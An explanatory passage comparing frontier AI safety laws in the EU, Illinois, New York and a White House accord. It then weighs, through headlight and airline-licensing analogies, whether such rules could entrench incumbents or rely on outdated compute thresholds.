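New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reports. Its definitions and duties closely resemble those in the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the New York act does not require audits.

| Measure | Independent testing | Incident reports | Proof before release | Liability |
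|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly, since the Commission can test models | Yes | Partly, since companies must assess and reduce risks but need no approval | Fines, with compensation under other laws |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | From 2028 | No, companies publish their own assessments | Fines only |
| New York RAISE Act | No | From 2027 | No, companies publish their own assessments | Fines only |
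| White House accord | Voluntary audits | No duty to tell the government | No | None |

None of the four requires AI companies to insure against harm they might cause. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could still help enforce the accord. If executives knew of a safety problem from internal staff reports, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover their personal liability. This could make executives act on reports, but it could also make them prefer not to receive any. Aviation's confidential reporting system was designed to avoid that problem.

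### Can rules come too early?

In *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025) warn that excessive regulation could stifle innovation and protect companies that already dominate the market. They credit light regulation in the 1990s with helping the internet to grow, but concede that it also contributed to market concentration.

Car headlights show how a rule can preserve an old design. From 1940, American cars used standard sealed headlights, with the bulb, reflector and lens in one unit. The seal kept out the dirt and damp that had dulled the reflectors of older lamps. But American rules required sealed units until 1983, about twenty years after European manufacturers introduced brighter halogen bulbs that drivers could replace separately.

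Legislators can reduce this danger by specifying a result instead of a design. An American standard for 1968 cars limited how far the steering column could move towards the driver in a 30 mph crash, but let engineers choose how to meet that limit. The AI laws partly repeat the headlight mistake, because they identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used in training. A developer with a more efficient method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a forecast that more than 200 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030, compared with a handful today, so the threshold may by then cover many ordinary models.

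OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which fits the suspicion that large companies welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. But the law places its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, so it gives OpenAI and Anthropic little protection from small rivals.

Licences could protect established AI companies from competition. From 1938, a federal board decided which airlines could fly between American states, and it admitted no new major airline for 40 years. Congress ended federal control of routes and fares in 1978 but kept the safety rules, and flying continued to become safer. Airlines had not needed protection from competitors to be safe. Licences for powerful AI could likewise be open to any company that passed the safety tests, but small companies might not be able to afford the tests.
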